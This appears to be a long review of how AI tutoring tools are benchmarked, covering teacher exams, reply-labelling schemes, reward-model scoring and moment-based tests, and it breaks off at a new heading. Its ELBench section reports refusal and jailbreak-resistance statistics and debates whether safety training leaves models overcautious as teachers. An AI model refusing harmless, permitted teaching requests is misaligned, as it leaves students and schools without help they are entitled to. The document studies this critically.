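Few education companies test their products on published research benchmarks, perhaps because an open benchmark helps competitors as much as the company itself and may show that a competitor's product is better. Schools could change this by asking for results before they buy. UNESCO has called for institutions to validate generative AI tools before adopting them, according to *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026), but companies can ignore the recommendation until buyers act on it. Investors may be starting to take notice of benchmarks. Edtech Insiders quotes Jennifer Carolan of the venture capital firm Reach Capital, who was impressed that a team from her Stanford class had reached the leaderboard of TutorBench, a tutoring benchmark from Scale AI, within a few weeks. But if students can do that in a few weeks, a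 place on the leaderboard may be weak evidence that a tutor works.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* that benchmark builders favour tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results. They matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software, to occupations in the American labour market. Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks but accounted for only 7.6% of employment. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, received 1.4% of the test examples. A conversation meant to help a child understand fractions a month later has neither clear instructions nor an easily checked result.

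Hardy and Kim go further and argue that economic motives keep education out of studies of AI's effects on work, naming GDPval as an example. They are right that GDPval omits teachers, who are not among the 44 occupations listed in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). The designers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then chose the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. The list does include child, family and school social workers, although Hardy and Kim say that GDPval leaves out social work. Adding teachers would not have brought in tutoring, because GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people.

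More recent benchmarks do include education, so the complaint that economic benchmarks ignore it is out of date. *JobBench* has a small category for education and library work, although Li and colleagues merge it with three others when they report results. *Agents' Last Exam* also covers education. The two leading models that Sun and colleagues compared on it in June 2026 scored below 25% in education, their lowest result in any reported field, and roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment. But *Agents' Last Exam* accepts only tasks that end in something checkable, such as a file or a spreadsheet, so an agent could do well on its education tasks without being good at explaining fractions to a child.

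Foundations have started to fund work that companies won't. In November 2024 the Gates Foundation committed $1,755,137 over two years to the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, for a benchmark for AI maths tutors that is meant to help both school districts and product developers (Gates Foundation, *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A year later the foundation gave Stanford $1,899,805 for two years of research on AI maths tutoring in schools (Gates Foundation, *Stanford University*, 2025).

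The largest effort is the K-12 AI Infrastructure Program, a $26 million scheme for open datasets, benchmarks and models run by the American education non-profit Digital Promise (2026) with several partners. Its six funders include the Gates Foundation, the Walton Family Foundation and Learning Commons, which also builds its own tools for evaluating the output of education software. Digital Promise expects to award about 30 grants over four years and announced the first four in June 2026. These will fund a benchmark for spotting misconceptions in students' written science answers, a comparison of speech recognition systems on educational recordings, simulated students that need less human data, and a dataset for assessing students during lessons.

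These projects address the shortage of data, but judging by their titles, none of the four will measure how much students learn from a tutor. The grants are also small for that purpose. The grant-search site Granted AI lists first-round awards of $50,000 to $250,000 for projects of six to twelve months. At the $50 per participant that Contractor and Reyes paid, comparing two tutors with 3,140 students would cost $157,000 in payments alone, and comparing ten would cost $785,000. A trial in ordinary lessons might not need to pay students, but staff, testing and the schools' cooperation would still cost money.

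### Should there be one benchmark at all?

Some of these obstacles would matter less if the field stopped looking for a single accepted benchmark. Christie and colleagues provide much of the argument for this. There is no ideal next sentence for a tutor to say to a confused student in the way that there is a correct answer to a maths question, so a developer has no answer key to test against. They recommend that developers write down what their own product should do and test it after every change, much as programmers test software. Their tool, FlexEval, can replay past conversations that went wrong to see whether a new version repeats the mistake. The students' data can stay on the developer's own computers.

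Another argument against a universal benchmark is that developers train models to do well on whatever test the field accepts. If that test rewarded the wrong kind of teaching, the mistake would spread across products. A mistake in one of several competing benchmarks would do less damage.

Perpetual Baffour, research director at The Learning Agency, argues for shared benchmarks. Companies choose which results to publish, and a school can't compare two products that have each passed their own tests. Open benchmarks also attract people who would not otherwise work on education. The Learning Agency's public competition to detect AI-written essays drew more than 10,000 participants and nearly 100,000 submissions. Benchmarks that include students who have special needs or are still learning English can also reveal failures that a company might not look for.

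Baffour's argument about comparison is the stronger one for schools, because they cannot use a company's private tests to decide which product to buy. But it supports shared benchmarks, not necessarily a single one. Nearly every product for children needs to get facts right and avoid abusive language, so one test of those requirements could serve almost everyone. Whether one test of teaching could do the same depends on whether the tutor that teaches fractions best to ten-year-olds is usually also the best at helping a sixteen-year-old with an essay. Researchers can measure this. If it is, a benchmark validated in one subject would be a reasonable guide to others; otherwise, each combination of subject and age needs its own validation, with at least 1,570 students per tutor.

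## What do exam-style tests of subject and teaching knowledge measure?

The exam is the oldest and cheapest benchmark design. A model answers a set of questions, and a program compares its answers with a key. No students take part, so a developer can score a new model on the day it comes out. Most of these exams cover school subjects, but a few cover teaching itself.

### Exams for teachers

The Pedagogy Benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions from exams that Chile's Ministry of Education sets for teachers. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* that many countries have no written exam of this kind and assess trainees in the classroom instead. The few similar exams they found elsewhere did not have an open licence.

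Lelièvre and colleagues started with 9,978 questions in Spanish. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, translated them into English, and a bilingual reviewer checked a sample. The ministry reuses questions, so a text-matching program removed duplicates, which made up more than 30% of the total in many years. An expert in pedagogy then rejected questions that were unclear, tested only subject knowledge, or depended on Chilean law or culture. Next, 36 models took the test. On about a tenth of the questions, at least 31 models chose the wrong answer. Lelièvre and colleagues found flaws in these questions, such as ambiguous wording or more than one correct option, and dropped them too. That left 920 questions on general teaching and 223 on special educational needs.

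In one special-needs question, the model reads about Rodrigo, a restless preschool pupil who leaves tasks unfinished and hides his classmates' things. It must choose whether support should focus on the social, health, cognitive or emotional area. The correct answer is listed as cognitive, though a teacher could reasonably argue for social or emotional. The question also doesn't test whether the model can help a pupil like Rodrigo.

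Lelièvre and colleagues tested 97 models, using prompts that included three solved examples and an instruction to reply with a letter only. Scores ranged from 28% for Llama 3.2 1B, barely better than guessing, to 89% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the general questions, and from 29% to 86% on the special-needs questions. Over 20 runs of the general test on each of eight models, no model's score had a standard deviation above 0.43 percentage points. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. With 899 scored questions, a result near 88% has a margin of error of about ±2 points, so the top three models (88.8%, 87.9% and 87.4%) were effectively tied.

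These scores date from June 2025, and the project adds new models to a public leaderboard, so the record of 89% is almost certainly out of date. Among models that cost $0.10 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), the best score rose from 50% in April 2024 to 82% in June 2025. At that price, running all 899 questions costs less than five cents if each prompt takes about 500 tokens.

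Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that human teachers would score about 50% on the benchmark. They used the results of more than 25,000 Chilean teachers and gave each question the average score on the exam it came from. The estimate is rough because teachers sit exams only in their own subjects. Qwen-3 8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 74%. It is hard to believe that this model would teach much better than the average candidate in Chile, so the benchmark probably doesn't measure the ability to teach.

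It's also unclear how much of the score reflects knowledge of teaching. Results on the general and special-needs parts correlated at 0.94, and Lelièvre and colleagues did not check whether the benchmark ranks models differently from a general knowledge test such as MMLU. That check is needed because Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with different labels often rank models alike. LearnLM 1.5 Pro, which Google had tuned for teaching, scored 77%, slightly below the general-purpose GPT-4o at 78%. LearnLM may have started from a weaker model, but its training as a tutor did not give it an obvious advantage on the exam.

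### Exams for students

Other benchmarks test what a tutor should know about its subject. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 3,259 Chinese exam questions in nine school subjects for *K-12EduBench* and tested 23 models in three ways.

The first was subject knowledge. A plain percentage treats easy and hard questions alike, so Ye and colleagues used item response theory, a method from human testing that estimates an examinee's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. The probability of a correct answer is

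P = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and γ is the chance of guessing correctly. Suppose a four-option question has γ = 0.25 and α = 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty will answer correctly 62.5% of the time, and a model one unit more able about 80% of the time.

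The estimates changed the order of 17 models, but they correlated with the plain percentages at 0.94 or more in every subject except English (0.80). Test designers usually want hundreds of examinees before estimating three properties for every question, so with only 23 models the finer distinctions are probably unreliable.

For the second test, each model wrote out its solution, and OpenAI's o3 scored the steps for correctness, relevance and logical order. On 90 sampled questions, o3's scores correlated at 0.84 with scores given by graduate students in educational technology.

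In the third test, which is closer to teaching, the model read a question and decided which level of Bloom's taxonomy it targeted. The taxonomy sorts thinking skills into six levels, from remembering a fact to creating something new. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was wrong by 0.81 levels on average, compared with 1.65 for random guessing and 0.77 for three first-year university students. The students labelled only 90 questions, and their results are weak evidence of how well teachers would do. Models often relied on surface wording. For instance, they classified a question containing the phrase "which of the following statements is incorrect" as requiring students to evaluate something, when it only required them to apply a rule.

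Models' ability to solve a question was fairly separate from their ability to recognise its goal, which a subject exam alone would not have shown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first at recognising goals but 17th overall, while DeepSeek-R1 ranked second at problem solving and 21st at recognising goals.

Exams in school subjects are also becoming too easy. For *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write short-answer questions to match the Next Generation Science Standards, which many American schools follow. Software removed near-duplicates and questions at the wrong reading level. Three other models then checked the answers and the match with the standards, and any question on which they disagreed was removed. This left 1,078 questions for middle school and 1,150 for high school.

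Most of the nine open-weight models tested, which a school can download and run on its own computers, scored above 90%, and even the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, got about 80%. In many topics, more than half the questions were "trivial", meaning at least 95% of the models' answers to them were correct. Schroeder and colleagues themselves say the benchmark may be too easy.

One of them, a former science teacher, reviewed 240 of the questions. She found no wrong answers and judged that 236 matched their standard. But none of the 240 included a diagram or required the model to interpret data, which the standards expect of students. The order of the top models is also doubtful. OSS-120b, which came first with 98%, was on the panel that approved the questions. Disagreements on the panel led to the removal of only 89 questions, but the leading models were one point apart.

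### Do models trained for education score higher?

A school might expect a model trained for education to beat a general one. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ELBench*, tested this on seven general models and two specialised ones, InnoSpark-235B and its safety-tuned variant, Safe-InnoSpark. ELBench has four modules:

- General Capability has 894 questions from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.
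- Safety has 1,000 items on harmful requests, harmless questions that sound sensitive, and teaching situations.
- Basic Education has 45 longer tasks, such as planning a lesson or tutoring a simulated student (a language model that plays the learner).
- High-Level Cultivation has 500 multiple-choice questions about classroom judgement and 500 writing tasks, such as giving feedback.

Only part of ELBench is an exam. For open-ended tasks, an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' output) applied written criteria. The judge agreed with expert annotators almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

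The specialised models scored about 87% on Basic Education, behind the best general model's 95%, and came last on High-Level Cultivation. Three of the ELBench researchers also appear to have worked on InnoSpark, which makes this unfavourable result more credible. By contrast, Ye and colleagues had reported that education-optimised models consistently do better, but one such model, EduChat-SFT-13B, came last of 23 in their own results. They also seem to count ByteDance's Doubao, their top scorer, as education-optimised, whereas Jiang and colleagues class a later Doubao as general-purpose.

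A third result helps to reconcile the two. *OmniEdu* trained models of three sizes on about 61,000 educational examples and 9,000 general ones, and scores on curriculum, school-exam and tutoring benchmarks rose at every size. This comparison isolates the effect of training because it keeps the underlying model the same, whereas ELBench compares specialised models with newer and stronger general ones. Training for education can therefore improve a model that still scores below the next general release. Jiang and colleagues report that general models had caught up with InnoSpark within months.

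### When the models agree against the key

Ten models answered ELBench's 500 multiple-choice questions on classroom judgement. There were 140 questions that all ten answered correctly and 87 that none did. On 53 of those 87, all ten chose the same wrong option.

In one of these, the stated goal is to teach responsibility after a pupil has stood by while others bullied a classmate. The preferred answer in the key tells the pupil that standing by is itself wrong, but every model chose a gentler reply that invites the pupil to imagine how the victim felt. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models choose replies that sound like good teaching, because they are gentle or Socratic, over replies that serve the stated goal.

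The answer key could also be wrong. Language models expanded the questions from expert-written examples, and the experts who checked the questions had backgrounds in computer science, educational technology or assessment, so they may not have been practising teachers. If ten models agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong, there would be more reason to doubt the key on a question about bullying than on one in arithmetic, because experienced teachers might well side with the models.

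The Pedagogy Benchmark's rules called for inspecting any question that at least 31 of 36 models missed, so most of these questions would have been flagged. Jiang and colleagues kept them and treated the agreement as a finding about the models. Removing such questions can hide mistakes that models share, but keeping them can penalise models for disagreeing with a debatable answer key. An exam can't settle which of the two replies is better, but a trial comparing how pupils responded to them would help.

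### Safety and teaching

ELBench's safety module is useful because a model can know its subject and still respond badly to a child. Jiang and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores did worse on Basic Education (r = −0.83), and they suggest that training models to refuse requests makes them less open as teachers. The table gives some of these scores in per cent.

| Model | Refused when it should | Answered harmless questions | Resisted jailbreaks | Basic Education |
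|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.0 | 100 | 54.2 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5 | 100 | 100 | 94.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.4 | 100 | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 61.1 | 100 | 100 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.7 | 100 | 43.0 | 88.5 |
| InnoSpark-235B | 75.4 | 100 | 56.2 | 87.5 |
| Safe-InnoSpark | 99.7 | 99.7 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.0 | 100 | 67.6 | 84.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 70.5 | 79.2 |

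It is doubtful that refusal training made the models too cautious to teach, because such models should also have refused harmless questions, and almost none did. The three American models have the highest Basic Education scores and the lowest refusal rates, so much of the correlation may reflect differences between American and Chinese developers. Among the six Chinese models, the correlation between the two module scores is about −0.57, which could easily be chance with so few models. The Basic Education score is also based on only 45 tasks.

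A model that refuses more requests isn't always safer for children. Some of the requests concern political, ethnic or religious content that is sensitive in Chinese schools. Chinese models refused more of these than American models did, and the gap was 28.9 points wider than on universally harmful requests. A French school might prefer a tutor that discusses such subjects. But the Chinese models also refused more of the universally harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions, and that difference should concern any school. The ranking changed again on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. No model scored above 60% on the questions about harmful teaching practices, and Safe-InnoSpark did worst, with 38%.

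### Is teaching knowledge a necessary condition?

Lelièvre and colleagues say their benchmark can't measure classroom management, relationships with students or the ability to motivate them. They add that picking the best strategy from a list differs from planning a lesson or helping a student through a conversation. They argue that knowledge and practice are still probably related. Among human teachers, knowledge of pedagogy correlates with several measures of teaching quality, and a model that teaches well can probably answer questions about what it does. They did not test whether this relationship holds for models.

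Even if they are right, teaching knowledge, like subject knowledge, would be necessary for good teaching but not sufficient. The evidence from human teachers may also not carry over to models, because teachers learn theory alongside classroom practice, while a model can learn it from text. Hardy and Kim found that giving more weight to models with higher pedagogy scores did not improve the models' combined judgement of lessons.

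No one knows what score is too low, and people who get about half the questions right go on to teach. A product can also supply knowledge that its model lacks, as GPT Tutor's instructions did in the Turkish trial, so the necessary condition applies to the whole product, not just the model.

Exam scores are most useful for choosing among small, cheap models, whose scores still differ widely. For example, a school with poor internet access might need a model that runs on a phone, and could use the Pedagogy Benchmark to compare Google's Gemma 3n E4B, which scored 64%, with Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 28%. The scores hardly help a school choose among the top models, which all pass.

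When a student types "idk" under a percentages problem, a tutor has to write a hint, work out from the student's next message whether it helped, and try something else if it didn't. A multiple-choice test can check whether a model recognises a good hint among four options, but not whether it can do these things. Schroeder and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks with several turns of conversation. Some benchmarks, such as EduBench, already score longer teaching tasks with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Jiang and colleagues point out that a rubric applied to a finished transcript measures the form of a teaching move, not its effect on the learner. None of the four benchmarks compared its scores with what students learned.

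## How are a tutor's individual replies scored?

To score hints that a model writes itself, researchers usually take a recorded tutoring conversation, stop it just after the student makes a mistake, and ask the model for the tutor's next message. People or a program then score that message. The recording supplies the student's part, and every model responds to the same conversation, so none gets an easier one. However, researchers can't see how the student would have responded to the model's message.

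### Labelling each reply

Early studies each scored replies on their own list of qualities, so readers couldn't compare the results. One judged whether a reply sounded like a teacher's, another whether it showed care, and a third whether it targeted the error. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) combined these lists into eight dimensions and used them to build a benchmark called MRBench.

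| Dimension | What the annotator decides | Desired label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does the reply recognise that the student made a mistake? | Yes |
| Mistake location | Does it point to where the mistake is? | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | Does it state a final answer, right or wrong? | No |
| Providing guidance | Does it offer correct and relevant help, such as a hint, explanation or example? | Yes |
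| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes |
| Coherence | Does it follow logically from what the student said? | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural, not robotic? | Yes |

MRBench contains 192 maths conversations. Sixty come from Bridge, a set of excerpts from real tutoring of primary-school pupils. The other 132 come from MathDial, in which people tutored students played by a language model. Seven models wrote the next reply in each conversation. Each conversation also comes with an expert tutor's reply, and those from Bridge come with a novice's reply as well, for a total of 1,596 replies.

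Four trained annotators labelled every reply on each dimension, mostly with "yes", "to some extent" or "no". Two of them independently labelled 40 of the conversations, and their average kappa was 0.71, good agreement for this kind of judgement. The annotators had postgraduate degrees, but Maurya and colleagues do not describe them as teachers. The kappa therefore shows that trained people can apply the definitions consistently, but it does not show whether experienced teachers would accept them.

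The table shows the percentage of replies that received the desired label on five of the dimensions.

| Tutor | Identifies the mistake | Withholds the answer | Gives guidance | Makes the next step clear | Encouraging tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94 | 81 | 77 | 74 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 53 | 76 | 46 | 38 |
| Mistral | 93 | 86 | 64 | 70 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet | 85 | 95 | 59 | 61 | 55 |
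| Phi3 | 29 | 74 | 18 | 12 | 45 |
| Expert human | 76 | 91 | 67 | 76 | 92 |
| Novice human | 43 | 80 | 12 | 2 | 90 |

These models are all old now, but the results are still instructive. GPT-4 gave away the answer in 47% of its replies, and Maurya and colleagues call it a good question-answering system but a relatively poor tutor. It matched Llama-3.1-405B at finding mistakes and almost matched it on guidance, because its explanations were often useful even when they included the answer. Revealing the answer also lowered its actionability score, since a student who has the answer has little left to do. Adding up the eight dimensions would therefore partly penalise the same choice twice.

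A reply can withhold the answer and still be poor tutoring. Phi3, the weakest model, withheld it in 74% of its replies. The novice tutors withheld it in 80%, but only one of their 60 replies made the next step clear, and many amounted to "this is a good try".

In MRBench, the experts identified the student's mistake less often than five of the seven models did. Some experts may have deliberately let the student find the error, which the benchmark's definitions would count as failing to identify it. If so, MRBench penalises a choice that many teachers would defend. The experts were far more encouraging than any model, but nobody knows how much encouragement matters for learning.

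### Training a program to predict the labels

People have to label the replies of every new model, so a program that could do it would be useful. Maurya and colleagues tried Prometheus 2, a model trained to evaluate other models, but its labels correlated negatively with the human ones on most dimensions. Several of the same researchers then organised a competition, the BEA 2025 shared task, to test programs that label tutors' replies. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* that more than 50 teams took part. The teams received 2,476 labelled replies from 300 conversations and had to predict the labels of another 1,547 replies from 191 conversations.

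Four of the five tracks covered mistake identification, mistake location, guidance and actionability. The organisers ranked teams by macro-F1, which starts from two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of replies given that label by the program that deserve it, and recall is the share of replies deserving the label that the program found. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

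and macro-F1 is the average F1 over the labels. In the test set, 73.6% of the replies had a "yes" for mistake identification. A program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.736 and a recall of 1 for that label, so its F1 would be 0.85. Its F1 for the other two labels would be zero, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.28. Plain accuracy would make this useless program look fairly good, at 73.6%.

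The best macro-F1 was 0.72 for mistake identification, 0.60 for mistake location and 0.58 for guidance. When the organisers merged "yes" and "to some extent", the best score for mistake identification rose to 0.92, so the programs mostly had trouble with borderline cases. People also disagree about borderline cases. When the six organisers all labelled the same 83 replies, they reached a kappa of 0.64.

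In the fifth track, the programs had to identify which of nine tutors (seven models, an expert and a novice) wrote each reply. The best macro-F1 was 0.97. The tutors' styles are evidently so distinctive that a program could learn that a certain model usually finds the mistake, then answer "yes" for any reply in that model's style. Because the same tutors appeared in the training and test data, the scores in the other four tracks may overstate how well the programs would mark a new tutor's replies.

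### Comparing a reply with a reference

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to compare replies for their benchmark, *MathTutorBench*. Five of its seven tasks resemble an exam. The model being tested must solve a problem, break a solution into guiding questions, decide whether a student's solution is correct, find its first wrong step, and reach the right answer despite a student's error earlier in the conversation. The other two tasks ask for the tutor's next reply, one with a short prompt and the other with a long prompt that lists good teaching behaviours, such as asking guiding questions and not overwhelming the student.

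A reward model scores these replies. It reads a conversation and a reply and returns a single number, with higher numbers for better replies. Macina and colleagues trained it on pairs of replies to the same conversation. For pairs from MRBench, they treated the reply with more of the desired labels as the better one. For MathDial, they used its labels of what each teacher message was trying to do, and favoured messages that probed the student's understanding over those that gave away part of the solution. In its basic form, the training minimises

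loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the better reply scores 2.0 and the worse one 0.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.70, so training pushes the better reply's score up and the worse one's down.

Macina and colleagues tested the reward model on 482 cases from Bridge that were not in its training data. It scored the expert's reply above the novice's in 84% of them. General-purpose models used as judges picked the expert's reply less than 70% of the time, even when their prompt described good teaching. However, the benchmark is meant to compare strong models, and choosing between their replies is harder than telling "this is a good try" apart from an expert's rewrite.

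A tutor's final score is its win rate, the share of conversations in which the reward model scores its reply above the human teacher's. With the short prompt, Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough for a phone, won 64% of the time, as did LearnLM 1.5 Pro, Google's teaching model. GPT-4o won 50%. The small Llama solved only 60% of the maths problems, against 94% for LearnLM. Either a model that gets 40% of the problems wrong writes replies as good as those of a specialised tutor, or the reward model mostly rewards the form of a good reply, such as a friendly question. Results from longer conversations help somewhat in choosing between these explanations, since LearnLM still won 66% of the time but the small Llama won only 45%.

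The long prompt raised GPT-4o's win rate from 50% to 82% but barely changed LearnLM's. A developer comparing the two models would therefore choose a different one depending on whether they used the short or the long prompt.

Training a model narrowly to produce solutions may make it a worse tutor, but being good at maths doesn't seem to. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developers trained specifically for maths, solved 88% of the problems but won only 6% of the comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% and won 63%. Across all eight models, the correlation between solving problems and winning comparisons is close to zero (about −0.06). Macina and colleagues conclude that subject expertise and teaching ability form a trade-off, which is a broader claim than these results support.

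In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found something similar with KMP-Bench, which tests maths tutoring from kindergarten to eighth grade. On its conversation tasks, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B scored 58.3%, while its maths-trained version scored 30.8%.

KMP-Bench also compares each reply with a reference, but a language model wrote the reference. Shi and colleagues generated 4,600 tutoring dialogues and cut them off before one of the tutor's turns. They based the scoring on six principles from a book on teaching: challenge, explanation, modelling (demonstrating a method), practice, questioning and feedback. Each task's prompt specifies one or two principles that the tutor's reply should follow. An LLM judge decides whether the reply is better than, equal to or worse than the reference on four general criteria and three specific to each principle. On 300 sampled cases,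 the judge agreed with human experts on 89.8% of the criteria.

DeepSeek-V3 (73.1%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (72.5%) did best overall, but some models were strong on only some of the principles. LearnLM 2.0 Flash won 77% of comparisons on challenge and 74% on questioning, but only 43% on explanation and 25% on modelling. Training a model to ask questions may make it worse at demonstrating a method, even when the prompt calls for one. Because the prompt names the principle, KMP-Bench tests whether a model can carry out a teaching move on request, not whether it would have chosen the right one.

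### A separate rubric for each task

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has a separate rubric for each of its 1,490 tasks. Subject experts wrote the rubrics task by task because a good reply to a student who is confused about the Calvin cycle in biology has little in common with a good hint in statistics. The tasks cover six high-school science and maths subjects, and 828 include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. Each task asks the model to explain something again to a student who did not understand the first explanation, assess a student's solution, or give a hint on an unfinished one.

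Each rubric has between 3 and 39 criteria, which an LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4) marks as pass or fail. Critical criteria have a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 1. Some have a weight of −5 and penalise bad behaviour, such as giving the answer when the task calls for a hint. The score for a task is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

To check the judge, Srinivasa and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 2,475 criteria from a pool of 69 experts. On average, an expert agreed with the other two 75% of the time, and the judge agreed with the experts 78% of the time.

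When Srinivasa and colleagues published *TutorBench* in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 55.3%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Muse Spark now leads with 68.6%, GPT-5.4 Pro, dated March 2026, is second with 56.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is third. Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so apart from Muse Spark, no model released in the following nine months clearly improved on the earlier scores.

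To select hard tasks, Srinivasa and colleagues ran five models on every candidate task and kept only the tasks on which at least three models scored below 50%. The strongest model's original score of 56% is therefore weak evidence of how often it would fail with ordinary students. Scale Labs' page overstates the problem by describing that result as the model failing nearly half of the essential tutoring criteria.

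TutorBench also shows how scoring a single reply can penalise a tutor that explains in stages. OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT designed to encourage learning, scored 46.9%, more than eight points below GPT-5. Srinivasa and colleagues found that it often gave only part of an explanation and then asked the student a question. Under the rubrics, anything left for a later reply counts as missing, although many teachers recommend stopping to ask. But study mode's complete replies also met fewer criteria, and in one case it described a wrong solution as solid. The score therefore reflects both real faults and the effects of judging a single reply, and the only way to separate them is to let the conversation continue.

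### Does the help fit the moment?

Most of these schemes reward the same behaviour in every conversation, usually giving a hint without the answer. In August 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a preview of a benchmark, partly funded by the Gates Foundation, that takes the situation into account. According to Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), good tutoring means deciding what a particular student needs at a particular point.

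*When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, uses transcripts of 462 online maths sessions between 198 American pupils in grades 2 to 7 and 173 human tutors. They paid 27 teachers, all with more than three years' experience of teaching maths, to mark moments when a tutor made an important choice or should have made one. Several teachers then described each moment in their own words, and a language model converted the descriptions into labels. Some moments needed scaffolding because the pupil was struggling, while others needed harder thinking (a "push for rigor"), for instance when the pupil had answered several questions correctly and could now explain why the method works.

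The teachers often disagreed. When several of them judged the same moment, they all agreed 68% of the time on whether it called for scaffolding and 63% of the time on whether it called for harder thinking. Zhang and colleagues used the majority view and dropped ties, which left 738 moments for scaffolding and 260 for harder thinking. They then randomly chose 260 of the 738 to make a balanced set of 520.

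At each moment, the model being tested reads the transcript so far and takes over as tutor, writing three messages with two replies in between from a simulated student. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the student and can see what the real student went on to say, which helps it keep the same misconceptions. A program based on Claude Opus 4.8 then checks whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed for harder thinking, or over-scaffolded, meaning that it made the task easier than the moment required. To pass, the tutor must scaffold at a scaffolding moment or push the student at a harder-thinking moment, without over-scaffolding in either case.

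Each model replied to the moments under two prompts. The plain prompt only told it to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The evaluation-aware prompt explained the trade-off between scaffolding, over-scaffolding and pushing the student. The table gives the share of moments each tutor handled appropriately, first with the plain prompt, then with the evaluation-aware one.

| Tutor | Appropriate scaffolding | Appropriate push for harder thinking | Avoids over-scaffolding |
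|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.62 → 0.86 | 0.21 → 0.83 | 0.46 → 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.57 → 0.83 | 0.09 → 0.79 | 0.44 → 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.22 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.72 → 0.89 | 0.16 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.27 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.53 | 0.17 → 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.49 → 0.71 | 0.09 → 0.49 | 0.38 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.18 → 0.74 | 0.02 → 0.40 | 0.19 → 0.60 |
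| Human tutors (no prompt) | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

With the plain prompt, every model helped too much and rarely challenged the student. The evaluation-aware prompt improved every score, and for most models the choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. The leaderboard on Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview* page ranks models by the average of the first two columns under the evaluation-aware prompt, which puts Claude Opus 4.8 first among these seven. Under the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro would come first. The plain-prompt ranking is a better guide to what happens when a student asks an ordinary chatbot for help, while the evaluation-aware ranking is more useful to a company that writes its own instructions.

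The teachers looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the set contains an unusual number of the human tutors' mistakes. The tutors were also trained volunteers and college students, not experienced teachers. Their low scores therefore do not show that models teach better than people. Nobody had told the tutors what the scoring would reward, so the plain prompt gives the fairer comparison, and under it the human scores fall within the models' range.

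Two details of the scoring probably lower the human scores further. Turns in the transcripts average 9.5 words, so five turns total fewer than 50 words on average. A model can fit a hint, an explanation and a push for harder thinking into three long messages, and the scoring allows a tutor to scaffold and push in the same exchange. The scoring program also misses many pushes. On moments that teachers had described, it found 90% of the scaffolding but only 55% of the pushes. This would lower the models' scores as well.

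A high score also doesn't prove that a model adapts to the student. Zhang and colleagues compared the mix of moves that each tutor made in the two kinds of moment, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The human tutors' divergence was about 0.18. Claude Opus 4.8 had roughly the same value under both prompts, even though its score for pushing students quadrupled. It may have asked students to explain themselves more often in both kinds of moment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its behaviour more between the two, with values above 0.3 under the evaluation-aware prompt. Ai2 has since noted that the small samples used for these calculations pulled all the values towards zero.

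The models also had a narrower range of ways to challenge students. Under the evaluation-aware prompt, most relied heavily on asking students to justify their answers, while human tutors were more likely to step back and let students work alone. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can notice that a moment matters, which is one of the harder parts of tutoring. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether students learn more from tutors who score well.

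### One mistake, three replies

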